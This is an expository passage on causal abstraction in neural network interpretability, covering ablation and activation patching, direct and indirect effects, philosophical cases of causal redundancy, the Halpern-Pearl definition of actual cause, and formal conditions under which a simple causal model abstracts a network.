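# Causal abstraction and the causal relevance of components in neural networks

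## How a neural network is treated as a causal model

Causal abstraction is a theory that states the conditions under which a simple causal model correctly describes a more complicated one. In mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what neural networks do from their internal computations, the complicated model is a trained network and the simple one is a short algorithm that might explain its behaviour. To check whether the two match, researchers change something inside the network while it runs and see whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts.

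Researchers also use experiments of the same sort for the more modest task of finding which parts of a network matter for a given output. Two problems recur: removing a part may change nothing because another part performs the same function, and a part may appear to matter in an experiment even though it plays no role when the network runs normally.

### The parts of a transformer

Most of the experiments use transformers, the architecture behind ChatGPT, Claude and other current language models. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a score for every token that might come next.

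The network first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the "residual stream" as it changes from layer to layer. Layers change it only by adding to it, so at any depth it is the original token vector plus everything that earlier layers have added. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones.

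A layer's attention heads work in parallel to move information between positions. Each head takes information from the residual stream at one token and adds a transformed version of it at a later token. The layer's MLP (multi-layer perceptron) then works on each position separately. It expands the vector into a larger set of numbers, applies a nonlinear function to each, projects the result back to the original size, and adds it to the residual stream. The numbers in the larger set are called neurons, and there are typically four times as many of them as the residual stream has dimensions. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector at each position into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A standard function then converts the logits into probabilities.

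The outputs of the heads and MLPs are added together, so a researcher can calculate how much each one contributes directly to a logit. This breakdown is exact only if the researcher holds fixed the rescaling step just before the final matrix.

### Known rules, unknown roles

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) defines a causal model as a set of variables, each with its possible values, and a function for each variable that gives its value from the values of the others. One variable is a parent of another if changing it alone can change the output of the other's function. An intervention replaces a variable's function with a constant, so the variable no longer depends on its parents. Variables that depend on it are recomputed with their usual functions.

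A neural network fits this definition as it stands. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind study, treats the input text as the outside conditions, and the activations (the values inside the network) and the logits as the variables that follow from them. It uses do(*Z* = *z*′) for the intervention that sets *Z* to *z*′. The paper claims only that researchers can analyse the network causally, and leaves open whether the network has learned a causal model of the world or reasons about causes.

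Researchers who study a neural network have some advantages over economists and doctors, who have to guess at the causal structure and can rarely run the experiment they want. Network researchers have every function down to the last parameter, can read all the variables at once, and can run the same input again with a single change.

Geiger and colleagues grant that, in an obvious sense, we already have all the low-level causal facts about a neural network. A post from the Stanford AI Lab calls this something of a paradox, because one can follow a network's arithmetic step by step and still not know, for example, whether it is safe to deploy. The network's rules determine what the output would be after any intervention, but they do not identify which of the many variables matter for a given behaviour or what those variables stand for.

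It is unclear which parts of a network to treat as variables. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes neurons that respond strongly to several unrelated concepts, which makes the single neuron an awkward unit. Researchers also work with attention heads, whole layers, groups of neurons and directions in activation space. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) notes that a layer of *n* neurons has 2ⁿ possible groups, and directions that do not line up with individual neurons add more candidates. McGrath and colleagues used whole layers but conceded that this was probably too coarse.

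### Ablation and patching

The Stanford post illustrates interventions with a small network that adds three numbers by way of three hidden neurons, L1, L2 and L3. Suppose its rules are these:

L1 = *x*₃  
L2 = *x*₁ + *x*₂  
L3 = *x*₁ + *x*₂  
output = L1 + (0 × L2) + L3

On the input (1, 3, 5), the neurons take the values 5, 4 and 4, and the output is 9. On (4, 5, 6), they take the values 6, 9 and 9, and the output is 15. The table shows the new output when the first input is run again with one neuron overwritten, for three choices of replacement value.

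| Replacement value | L1 overwritten | L2 overwritten | L3 overwritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 4 | 9 | 5 |
| Mean over the two inputs | 9.5 | 9 | 11.5 |
| Value on (4, 5, 6) | 10 | 9 | 14 |

The first row is zero ablation, the second is mean ablation, and the last is activation patching, in which the new value comes from a run on another input. When the other input is unrelated and the aim is only to remove the information, researchers call this operation resample ablation.

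L2 never makes a difference because its weight is zero. Zero ablation moves the output by 5 for L1 and by 4 for L3, so L1 looks slightly more important. Patching moves it by 1 for L1 and by 5 for L3, which reverses the order. Both measurements are correct. An effect depends on both the original value and the value that replaces it, so a figure for "the importance of L1" means little without the replacement value.

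This is a reason to choose the replacement value carefully. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, observe that zero has no special meaning for an activation, and consider the mean slightly more principled. If a neuron's value is 10 on every input and later layers rely on that constant, setting it to zero can wreck the output even though the neuron doesn't distinguish between inputs. Mean ablation would replace 10 with 10 and change nothing. Zero ablation is also the most likely to put a network into a state that it never reaches by itself. *reward-lens* (2026), which presents a software library for studying networks that score answers, classes zero ablation as out of distribution by construction. Resampled values occur naturally, but they are noisy. McGrath and colleagues took replacements from 15 other prompts and averaged the results, because they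 varied a good deal from one replacement to the next.

Another advantage of patching over ablation is that the researcher can choose what to vary. Heimersheim and Nanda take the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". Ablating a component may make the model answer wrongly because the component deals with landmarks, English, or statements about location. Patching in values from "The Louvre is in" changes only the landmark, while patching in values from an Italian version of the original prompt changes only the language. However, a patch can reveal only components that respond to the difference between the two prompts.

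A patching experiment needs three runs. The researcher runs a normal ("clean") prompt, then an altered ("corrupted") prompt that calls for a different answer, and saves the activations. In the third run, the researcher repeats one of the two prompts but overwrites some of its activations with those from the other. Noising puts corrupted activations into the clean run to find patches that break the behaviour. Denoising puts clean activations into the corrupted run to find patches that restore the behaviour.

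### Measuring the change

The adding network has one output number. A language model has a logit for every token, so researchers need a way to score the change. The usual choice is the logit difference: the logit of the right answer minus that of a chosen wrong one, for example "Paris" minus "Rome" after "The Eiffel Tower is in". For denoising, Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, rescale it as follows:

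effect = (LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted)

A value of 0 means the patch had no effect, and a value of 1 means it fully restored the clean behaviour. If the logit difference is 4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and 2 after the patch, the effect is 6/8, or 0.75. The measure is still commonly used; *For What Reason?* (2026) applies a normalised version to a model's choice between "able" and "unable".

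Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference to probability for two reasons. A component that raises both answers' logits equally does not change the difference, and components add to logits, whereas adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Heimersheim and Nanda also warn that a patch that merely damages the network can appear to restore its behaviour, because the wrong answer has a large lead in the corrupted run and damage tends to reduce that lead. In the example above, damage that left the two answers level would give a logit difference of 0 and an effect of 4/8, so the component would appear to have restored half the behaviour when it had restored none.

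### Total, direct and indirect effects

A change to one component can affect the output by several routes. The standard terms for these effects come from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. In *Direct and Indirect Effects*, first published in 2001, Pearl (2013) considers a drug that causes headaches. Patients with headaches take aspirin, which in turn affects the disease. The total effect of the drug is the difference in recovery with and without it when aspirin use is free to vary. The natural direct effect is the change in recovery when patients take the drug but each patient's aspirin use is kept at what it would be without the drug. The natural indirect effect is the change in recovery when the drug is withheld but each patient takes the aspirin they would have taken with it.

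The direct and indirect effects need not add up to the total effect. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when given a drug, and the drug works only in combination with aspirin. The direct effect is zero because the drug fails without aspirin. If aspirin alone does nothing, the indirect effect is also zero, even though the treatment cures the patient.

In medicine the natural effects are hard to measure because nobody can observe the same patient both treated and untreated. With a network one simply runs the input twice. McGrath and colleagues give a toy model in which the output is *y* = *x* + *f*, where *x* copies the input *u*, and *f* is zero as long as *x* = *u* but takes the value *u* if *x* is anything else. Let *u* be 3. In the normal run *x* is 3, *f* is 0 and *y* is 3. Ablate *x* by setting it to zero:

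- The total effect is 0, because *f* jumps to 3 and *y* stays at 3.
- The direct effect is −3, because *y* falls to 0 if one holds *f* at its normal value.
- The indirect effect is +3, because *y* rises to 6 if *x* keeps its value and *f* takes the one it would have after the ablation.

An ordinary ablation measures the total effect, which would be zero for *x*. In a transformer, one can also easily calculate the direct effect on the logits by passing the component's output and its replacement value through the final matrix, with the rescaling step held fixed, and comparing the results. Only components at the position where the model makes its prediction can have a direct effect, because information from other positions must first pass through an attention head.

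Authors use the terms differently. Mueller and colleagues define the "indirect effect" of a component as the difference in output between a normal run and a run with that component overwritten. McGrath and colleagues call the same quantity, apart from its sign, the total effect. The names differ because Mueller and colleagues treat the input as the cause and the component as an intermediate step, whereas McGrath and colleagues treat the component as the cause. From here on, total, direct and indirect effects are effects of the component.

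### Necessary, sufficient, and what it represents

According to Heimersheim and Nanda, noising tests whether a component's clean value is necessary to maintain the behaviour, and denoising tests whether it is sufficient to restore it. Logic gates show why the two results can differ. Suppose components A and B both have the value 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, and the output depends on them through an AND gate or an OR gate. The researcher patches A alone.

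| Output rule | Clean run | Corrupted run | A noised | A denoised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A AND B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A OR B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Noising reveals A in the AND gate but misses it in the OR gate, and denoising does the reverse. *PatchLens* (2026), an introduction to these techniques for non-experts, gives the rule that an unchanged output after a patch means the relevant information was encoded elsewhere. These misses are a problem for that rule. In the AND gate, restoring A alone changes nothing, even though A holds half of what the network needs.

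"Sufficient" also needs a qualification, because a late component computes its clean value from the clean values of everything before it. Restoring that one value therefore also restores what earlier components contributed to it. In Heimersheim and Nanda's made-up circuit for completing "Nobel Peace" with "Prize", an attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a neuron combines the two words and raises the logit of "Prize". Denoising the neuron alone restores the answer, but noising shows that the head is also necessary.

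One can correctly identify what a component represents without learning anything about its role. In the adding network, L2 equals *x*₁ + *x*₂ on every input, so comparing its values with that sum would show a perfect match, even though L2 does not affect the output. L3 holds the same sum, and the output depends on it. The patch that produced 14 is some evidence for both facts about L3, because 14 is the result of adding 4 + 5 to the 5 from the original input. One patch cannot rule out that L3 would behave differently on other numbers.

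A researcher can therefore make two kinds of mistake. The first is to miss a part that matters. In the toy model, *x* supplies the whole output when nobody intervenes, but ablating it has no total effect because *f* replaces its contribution. Noising one side of an OR gate fails in the same way. The second is to credit a part that does not matter, because the intervention puts the network into a state that no ordinary input produces. The output then changes for reasons unrelated to how the network normally computes its answer.

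## What philosophers' cases show about dependence, redundancy and relevance

An ablation shows what a network's output would have been without a component. An influential philosophical theory likewise defines causes by what would have happened without them. Philosophers have raised several problem cases for that theory, and the same cases arise in networks.

### Counterfactual dependence and causal chains

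David Lewis's *Causation* (1973) starts from David Hume's description of cause and effect: "if the first object had not been, the second never had existed". As Baltimore (2011) states the theory, an event *e* causally depends on a separate event *c* if both occurred and *e* would not have occurred without *c*. Lewis held that *c* causes *e* if a chain of dependences connects them, for example if *e* depends on *d* and *d* depends on *c*, even if *e* would have occurred without *c*.

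The chain helps with preemption. Suppose Suzy throws a rock at a bottle, and Billy, who was about to throw his own, sees this and puts his rock down. The bottle breaks. It would have broken without Suzy's throw, because Billy would have thrown instead, so the breaking does not depend on her throw. But the breaking depends on her rock being in mid-air, since Billy has given up by then, and the rock being in mid-air depends on her throw. These two links make her throw a cause of the breaking.

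Lewis does not reason from an effect back to its cause when he considers what would have happened if Suzy's rock had not been in mid-air. On his view, Suzy would still have thrown it, it would somehow have failed to get that far, and Billy would still have put his down. He therefore rejects the inference that Suzy could not have thrown her rock and that Billy would then have thrown his. Interventions on a network automatically work the same way, because overwriting an activation in layer 10 leaves layers 1 to 9 as they were.

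The toy model from McGrath and colleagues has the same structure. Ablating *x* does not change the output *y*, because *f* replaces *x*'s contribution. But when *x* is normal, *f* stays at 0. Once it has done so, *y* depends on *x*'s contribution, which in turn depends on *x*. So *x* is a cause of *y* on Lewis's account, even though ordinary ablation does not reveal this.

Chains of dependence do not identify the causes in cases of overdetermination. If Suzy's and Billy's rocks hit the bottle at the same moment, each hard enough to break it alone, the breaking does not depend on either rock at any point in its flight. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) uses this case to explain why ablating components one at a time can miss causes.

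They also fail if Billy throws a moment after Suzy and her rock hits the bottle first. Billy's rock is already on its way, so the bottle would have broken even if Suzy's had vanished just before impact. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*, doubts about preemption led Lewis to revise his theory substantially in lectures first published in 2000. In the later version, as Mueller summarises it, a cause may influence how or when an effect occurs, not only whether it does.

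In other cases, the chain rule counts too many things as causes. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. His survival depends on his ducking, and his ducking depends on the boulder. The chain rule therefore counts the boulder as a cause of his survival, but he would also have survived without it. Counterfactual dependence is not transitive, because *C* can depend on *B*, and *B* on *A*, without *C* depending on *A*.

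Such a network is easy to build. Let B and C both copy A, and let the output be B − C. When A is 1, the output is 0. Ablating B changes the output to −1, and ablating A changes B from 1 to 0. But ablating A leaves the output at 0, because its effects through B and C cancel.

Mueller cites two conditions from the computer scientist Joseph Halpern that together rule out such cases: A must be able to produce every value that B can take, and every path from A to the output must run through B, which makes B a bottleneck. Mueller thinks single neurons are rarely bottlenecks, because a layer of *n* neurons offers *n* separate paths between a neuron before it and a neuron after it. The whole residual stream after a layer could serve as a bottleneck, but it is usually too coarse a unit to interpret. So A may make no difference to the output even if a circuit diagram has an arrow from A to B and another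 from B to the output.

### The Halpern-Pearl definition

Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, does without chains. He returns to simple dependence but lets one hold other variables fixed while testing for it. The definition applies to a causal model with its input already given. A set of variables *X* with values *x* is an "actual cause" of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

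- **AC1.** *X* really has the values *x*, and the outcome really occurs.
- **AC2.** There are other values *x*′ for *X*, and a set *W* of other variables, such that the outcome does not occur if one sets *X* to *x*′ and holds *W* at its actual values.
- **AC3.** No smaller subset of *X* meets AC1 and AC2.

If *W* is empty, AC2 is ordinary counterfactual dependence. AC3 removes unnecessary members from a cause. Without it, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also be a cause. When a cause has several members, Halpern calls each one part of a cause.

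To apply this to the case in which Suzy and Billy both throw and Suzy's rock arrives first, Halpern uses separate variables for throwing and hitting. Suzy's rock hits if she throws. Billy's rock hits if he throws and Suzy's doesn't hit. The bottle breaks if either rock hits.

| | Suzy's rock hits | Billy's rock hits | Bottle breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both throw | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Suzy does not throw | 0 | 1 | 1 |
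| Suzy does not throw, "Billy's rock hits" held at 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Billy does not throw | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The third row makes Suzy's throw a cause, with *W* containing only "Billy's rock hits". No choice of *W* makes Billy's throw a cause, because Suzy's rock still breaks the bottle when he does not throw, whichever variables are held at their actual values.

If two units, both at 1, feed an OR gate, setting one to 0 leaves the output at 1, whether or not the other is held fixed, so neither unit is a cause by itself. Setting both to 0 changes the output, so the pair is the cause and each unit is part of it. With an AND gate, each unit would be a cause by itself. Two earlier versions of the definition allowed *W* to take values that it did not actually have. Under those versions, one could set the second unit to 0 and find that the first made a difference, so each unit was a cause in the OR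 gate as well. Halpern's version distinguishes the two gates, which he considers arguably an advantage.

The definition also gives the intuitive answer for the hiker, at least in a model with one variable each for the boulder, the ducking and the survival. Without the boulder, he survives whether or not one holds the ducking fixed, so the boulder is not a cause of his survival.

### Freezing other components

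Researchers apply the same test as AC2 when they freeze other components during an ablation. In the toy model, for example, *x* has a direct effect on *y* because ablating *x* with *f* held at 0 changes *y*. So *x* satisfies AC2 with *f* as the only member of *W*.

Which components one freezes can determine whether a test finds an effect. In one of Halpern's models, B and C both copy A, D is B OR C, and every variable is 1. Setting A to 0 sets D to 0, so A is a cause. But if one freezes C at 1 and tests only the path through B, D stays at 1, and the same happens if one freezes B instead. A researcher who tested the paths one at a time would find no effect through either. The definition avoids this because it allows *W*, the set of frozen variables, to be empty.

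Freezing can also identify something as a cause that most people would reject. In one of Halpern's examples, a bodyguard puts an antidote in a victim's coffee. An assassin adds poison, but only because the antidote is there, and the victim survives. If the poison is held in place and the antidote removed, the victim dies. The antidote therefore counts as a cause of survival, although the bodyguard only neutralised a threat he had caused himself. Halpern's remedy is to disregard situations that are much less normal than the actual one. The test relies on such a situation here, because the assassin in the story would not add poison without the antidote. Freezing components in a network can likewise create a combination of states that no input would produce.

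The result also depends on the choice of variables. Suppose we add three variables to the OR model to record whether only the first unit is on, only the second, or both, and compute the output from these. If we hold "only the first" and "only the second" at their actual value of 0 and set the first unit to 0, "both" becomes 0 and so does the output. The first unit is then a cause by itself. Halpern defends this result on the grounds that someone who includes such variables cares how the outcome came about. Researchers cannot add variables that a network does not compute, but they do choose between neurons, heads and whole layers, and that choice can change the answer in the same way.

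Two systems with the same input-output behaviour can also differ in which components are causes. *A DSEL for Studying and Explaining Causation* (Walkingshaw and Erwig, 2011) describes a private who charges if a general or a major orders it, and both do. In one model, the orders go straight to the private, so the two officers play the same role. In the other, the general's order blocks the major's, which makes the general alone the cause. The private does the same thing in both models for all four combinations of orders. In a neural network, a researcher can distinguish these two arrangements by reading the internal values and checking whether one component suppresses the other.

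### Finding causes by computation

Causes made up of many variables are hard to find. Halpern considers an election that one candidate wins by 17 votes to 2. No single vote made a difference, but if eight of the winner's voters had switched, the other candidate would have won by 10 to 9, so each of the 24,310 possible groups of eight is a cause. Halpern also proves that deciding whether even a single variable is a cause is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every model.

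*Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (Strobel, Azeem and Leue, preprint, August 2026) computes all the causes of a network's prediction under Halpern's definition. The variables are yes-or-no facts about the input, such as whether a loan applicant has a high income or a negative cashflow, and a causal model specifies how these facts affect one another. For each candidate cause, the algorithm considers a large group of choices of *W* at once and calculates the highest and lowest scores the network could give. If the prediction cannot change within those limits, the algorithm discards the group. If it must change, the candidate is a cause. Otherwise the algorithm splits the group and tries again.

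The method handled models with up to 28 variables within three minutes per case. In 68.7% of cases it found more than one minimal cause, so a method that reported only one would often have left out others. However, these causes are features of the input rather than components of the network, and a single layer of a language model has far more than 28 neurons.

### Redundancy in continuous networks

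Activations come in degrees, whereas a bottle hit by a rock either breaks or doesn't. In Mueller's main example, two neurons each raise the activation of a third, B. Either one alone brings B close to its maximum, and the other then adds little. A simple rule with this behavior is B = min(1, A₁ + A₂), where A₁ and A₂ are the activations of the first two neurons. The table shows how much B falls when A₁, A₂ or both are set to zero.

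| Value of A₁ and of A₂ | B | Fall when one is removed | Fall when both are removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.4 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

At 1, removing either neuron alone changes nothing, as with the rocks. At 0.6, removing either one lowers the output by 0.4. Testing them one at a time would therefore identify both neurons but underestimate their joint effect, since the separate effects add up to 0.8 and removing both lowers the output by 1. The separate effects add up to the joint effect only at 0.5 or below.

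Mueller considers the objection that these problems apply only to all-or-nothing causes, whereas networks are continuous. He accepts that continuous measures make partial causes easier to handle. But a neuron can still strongly affect another neuron that strongly affects the output, and have almost no effect on the output itself. Researchers also tend to make continuous effects binary again by keeping only components whose effects exceed a threshold. A threshold of 0.2 would keep the two neurons at 0.6 and drop the two at 0.9, although each neuron at 0.9 comes closer to being enough by itself.

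Mueller also does not accept that a faster search justifies missing some components. Networks may encode some kinds of information more redundantly than others. If so, the missed components would not be a random sample, and the resulting picture of the network would be skewed.

In 2024 Mueller conceded that nobody had yet shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, though there were examples of preemption, such as "backup heads" that take over when other heads are ablated. There was also evidence that redundancy is common, since one can often remove many of a model's weights without much loss of performance. But Mueller expected that components with the same effect would usually each contribute a measurable share, and that these shares would add up, as in the last row of the table. To demonstrate overdetermination, one would need to show that ablating either of two components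 alone has little effect but ablating both has a large one. One would also need to show that neither component becomes more active when the other is removed, because otherwise the case might be preemption.

Mueller says that in preemption a simple ablation would find the first component, and that one would then have to ablate that component to find the backup. But the simple ablation finds the first component only if the backup does not fully replace it. If Suzy does not throw, the backup thrower still breaks the bottle, so an experimenter who removed one thrower at a time and looked only at whether the bottle broke would find neither.

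### Positive interventions and local dependencies

One of Mueller's two main recommendations is to use positive as well as negative interventions. Mueller suggests ablating a component when it is active, giving it a high activation when it is inactive, and keeping it if the ablation weakens the behaviour or the high activation produces it. With A₁ and A₂ both at 0, setting either one to 1 raises B from 0 to 1, so the positive intervention would find the two neurons that ablation missed. Mueller presents the combined method as a more general form of noising and denoising that does not require a matched pair of prompts.

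A positive intervention shows that a component can produce a behaviour, but not that it did so on a given input, because an idle backup would also pass this test. Varied data can help to distinguish components with similar effects. Mueller imagines one neuron that responds to geographical terms and another that responds to political terms, both of which promote country names. They might look interchangeable on a narrow set of questions but would behave differently on other text.

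The other recommendation is to keep some local dependencies, meaning components that affect another part of the circuit but have little effect on the output by themselves. Mueller illustrates this with Pythia 70M, a small language model that can continue a numbered list with "4" after items 1, 2 and 3. Marks and colleagues had found a circuit for this behaviour. It consisted of features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a layer's activations with a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. One was a "succession" feature in layer 3, which promotes the next item in a sequence. But it had no inputs in the circuit, because the search had kept only features with a large enough effect on the final answer.

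Mueller repeated the search but measured the effect on the succession feature instead of on the answer, which revealed how the network builds that feature. Layer 0 features detect particular numbers, layer 1 features detect sequences of numbers in any order, and layer 2 features detect increasing sequences. A parallel chain leads from features for commas to features for comma-separated lists of numbers. The result also suggested that the layer 3 feature deals mainly with numbers rather than with ordered lists of every kind.

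This is a single example, and Mueller labelled the features by hand. It also shows a drawback of keeping local dependencies, because the new circuit included a feature for numbers inside citations, which probably reflects the many citations in that dataset. Keeping every local dependency would make the circuit too large to understand. Mueller thinks a researcher who only wants to edit or prune a model may need just the components that affect the output, while one who wants to predict how the model will behave on new inputs should keep at least some of the others.

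### What makes a part belong to a mechanism

In a related debate, philosophers of science ask which parts of a system belong to the mechanism behind a given behaviour. They call this relation constitutive relevance. For instance, only some of a worm's neurons belong to the mechanism by which it backs away from a touch on the head.

Carl Craver's book *Explaining the Brain* (2007) proposed the mutual manipulability test. A part belongs to a mechanism if one can change the behaviour of the whole by changing the part, and change the part by changing the behaviour of the whole. Critics replied that the second condition makes no sense. A proper intervention on the whole would have to affect the part only through the whole, but a worm's movement, for example, consists of what its parts do, so one cannot change the movement without changing some of the parts directly.

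Craver, Glennan and Povich, in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited* (2021), avoid this problem by treating the behaviour as a process with an input (the touch) and an output (the retreat). They replace the old test with "matched interlevel experiments", which have four conditions:

- If one touches the worm while inhibiting the neuron, the retreat changes or does not happen.
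- If one stimulates the neuron, the worm retreats.
- If one touches the worm and it retreats, the neuron fires.
- The activity that one inhibits or stimulates is of the same kind as the activity that the touch produces, and its strength falls in an overlapping range.

Together these are meant to show that the neuron lies causally between the touch and the retreat. Şerban (2026), in *Rethinking interlevel experiments*, objects that this reduces constitutive relevance to causal mediation. This objection matters less for research on networks, where most experiments are designed to measure causal mediation.

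The matching condition is also useful for networks. Craver and colleagues point out that brushing a worm's head makes a certain neuron fire faster, and that extreme stimulation can kill that neuron, but that brushing the worm's head cannot kill it. Both causal links are real, but they involve different levels of activity. Similarly, if a prompt raises a component's activation to 2, and a researcher changes the output by setting that activation to 50, the two results do not show that the prompt affects the output through that component.

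Craver and colleagues offer their conditions as sufficient but not necessary. If a surgeon removes one of a person's kidneys, the other usually compensates, so the inhibition experiment shows no effect even though both kidneys were working. The conditions also miss parts that have to stay the same for the mechanism to work. A bicycle will not move without the bottom bracket, which holds the pedal axle in place, but stimulating the bracket does not make the bicycle move.

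Baumgartner and Casini (2025) conclude in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation* that if a part fails one of the conditions, nothing follows about whether it belongs to the mechanism. In his book, Craver had used the older test to argue that changes in blood flow in the brain are not part of the mechanism for a mental task, because people can still perform the task when those changes are prevented. Under the revised test, no conclusion follows from that result. Likewise, if ablating a component has no effect on a network's output, that does not show that the component is irrelevant.

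L2 in the adding network never affects the output, whereas A₁ in the rule B = min(1, A₁ + A₂) is redundant only when A₂ is on. When A₁ and A₂ are both at 1, ablating A₁ has no more effect than ablating L2. Craver's 2007 test for irrelevance would not decide either case, because it requires manipulation to fail in both directions, and both L2 and A₁ can vary with the input. A positive intervention distinguishes them, since raising A₁ when A₁ and A₂ are both off raises B, whereas raising L2 does nothing. Even that would not prove L2 irrelevant, because raising one input to an AND gate also does nothing when the other input is off. L2's irrelevance is established by its zero weight, which can be read from the network's rules.

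Baumgartner and Casini also construct a case in which a part passes all four conditions although the input never affects the output through it. An input sets a component Ω directly and may also set a component Φ. What Φ and the output respond to depends on the background conditions, which can take three forms:

| Background | What sets Φ | What the output depends on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Always on | Ω AND Φ |
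| 2 | Not the input | Φ |
| 3 | The input | Ω |

Suppose an experimenter happens to run the inhibition test in background 1, where switching Φ off switches the output off. In background 2, stimulating Φ switches the output on. In background 3, the input switches on both Φ and the output. The values of Φ match throughout, so Φ passes. But there is no single background in which the input changes Φ and Φ in turn changes the output.

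As a remedy, Baumgartner and Casini suggest keeping the background the same and blocking the other path. One changes the input while holding Ω at the value it would have had without the change, and checks whether the output still responds. In this example it does not respond in any of the three backgrounds, so Φ fails the test. For a language model, the rest of the prompt is part of the background. So a component that passes an ablation test on one set of prompts and a stimulation test on another may not carry information from the input to the output on either set.

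## The formal theory: when a simple causal model abstracts a network

The adding network from the Stanford post returns *x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃. We could describe it with an algorithm that adds *x*₁ and *x*₂ to get a subtotal S, then adds *x*₃, or with one that starts by adding *x*₂ and *x*₃. Both give the right total on every input, so we have to look inside the network to choose between them, and causal abstraction is the theory of what we would have to find there.

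### Two causal models of one system

The theory began with the more general problem of when two causal models of the same system, one more detailed than the other, can both be right. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) starts with an example in which they cannot. Medical researchers once treated total cholesterol as a cause of heart disease and tested diets that raised or lowered it. Some trials found that more cholesterol led to more heart disease, and others found the opposite. Total cholesterol is the sum of LDL, which raises the risk, and HDL, which lowers it. A diet that adds LDL raises the total as much as one that adds the same amount of HDL, but it has the opposite effect on the risk. Raising total cholesterol therefore has no single effect on heart disease, and a model that uses the total as a cause conflicts with one that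 treats LDL and HDL separately.

Rubenstein and colleagues call the relation that fails here an exact transformation. It requires two maps. The map τ (tau) translates states of the detailed, low-level model into states of the simple, high-level one. The map ω (omega) translates interventions in the same direction. For every permitted low-level intervention *i*, two procedures must give the same result:

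- Carry out *i* on the low-level model, let the model run, and translate the final state with τ.
- Translate *i* with ω, carry out the translated intervention on the high-level model, and let that model run.

Mathematicians draw this as a square of arrows and say that the diagram commutes, because both routes from one corner lead to the same opposite corner. Geiger and colleagues write it as an equation, in which L is the low-level model, H is the high-level model, and "Solve" gives the values that all the variables take:

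τ(Solve(L after *i*)) = Solve(H after ω(*i*))

Rubenstein and colleagues stated the condition for probability distributions. Geiger and colleagues leave the probabilities out, since a network's rules are deterministic.

The map ω must meet two further conditions. First, every permitted high-level intervention needs at least one low-level counterpart, so that the simple model doesn't describe actions nobody could carry out. Second, if one low-level intervention includes everything another does, its translation must include everything the other's translation does. This lets one build up interventions step by step at either level. If B is an exact transformation of A, and C is an exact transformation of B, then C is also an exact transformation of A, so one can simplify a model in stages.

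In the adding network, suppose L3 stands for the subtotal S. On the input (1, 3, 5), overwriting L3 with 9 gives an output of 14. Setting S to 9 in the algorithm gives 9 + 5, which is also 14. If L2 stands for S instead, overwriting it with 9 leaves the network's output unchanged at 9, while the algorithm still gives 14. This one disagreement rules out L2 as S, even though L2 always has the right value for S. L3 agrees with the algorithm at every other value too, because the network's output is *x*₃ + L3.

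### Why exact transformation is too loose

The definition sets no minimum number of permitted interventions. Beckers and Halpern (2018) show in *Abstracting Causal Models* that, as a result, any two unrelated models can be exact transformations of each other. If each model is given a single input that occurs with certainty, and the only permitted intervention is doing nothing, then each has only one possible state, and τ can map one state to the other.

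A less extreme example allows some real interventions. In one model X₂ copies X₁, and in another X₁ and X₂ are independent. The only interventions allowed are setting X₁ in the first model and setting both variables to the same value in the second. If ω pairs "set X₁ to 0" with "set X₁ and X₂ to 0", each model is an exact transformation of the other, even though X₁ causes X₂ only in the first.

Beckers and Halpern respond by making τ determine ω. A low-level intervention corresponds to a high-level one only if τ maps the states that the first leaves possible to exactly the states that the second leaves possible. They also require that τ map at least one low-level state to each high-level state. They call the result an abstraction, and a "strong" abstraction if every high-level intervention also has a low-level counterpart.

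A sensible high-level description can fail to be a strong abstraction. Suppose the low-level model records an object's velocity, height and mass, and the high-level model records its kinetic and potential energy. Fixing the mass alone still leaves every combination of energies possible, so by the rule above it should count as doing nothing, yet it changes both energies because both depend on mass. Beckers and Halpern can keep the energy model as an ordinary abstraction only if they forbid interventions on mass alone and allow those that set velocity, height and mass together.

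Their strictest notion, constructive abstraction, rules out such overlaps by giving each high-level variable its own group of low-level variables. They conjectured that, given a few minor technical conditions, every strong abstraction is constructive. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) describes strong abstractions that are not constructive. Whether these refute the conjecture depends on which conditions count as minor.

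### Alignment and constructive abstraction

Geiger and colleagues build their account of neural networks on constructive abstraction. They begin with an alignment, which divides the low-level variables into non-overlapping groups, one for each high-level variable and one for the variables that the high-level description ignores. The alignment also gives each high-level variable a value map, which translates the values of its group into a value of that variable. Together, the value maps determine both τ and ω. The high-level model is a constructive abstraction of the low-level model if it is an exact transformation of that model under τ and ω.

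Beckers and Halpern illustrate the idea with an election. Ninety-nine people vote for or against a proposal after a campaign that may run either or both of two advertisements. The high-level model groups the voters into three sets of 33 whose members respond to the advertisements in the same way. In place of individual votes, it keeps only each group's total and the winner. Setting all 33 votes in a group sets the group's total, but setting one person's vote to "yes" doesn't, because the total still depends on the other 32.

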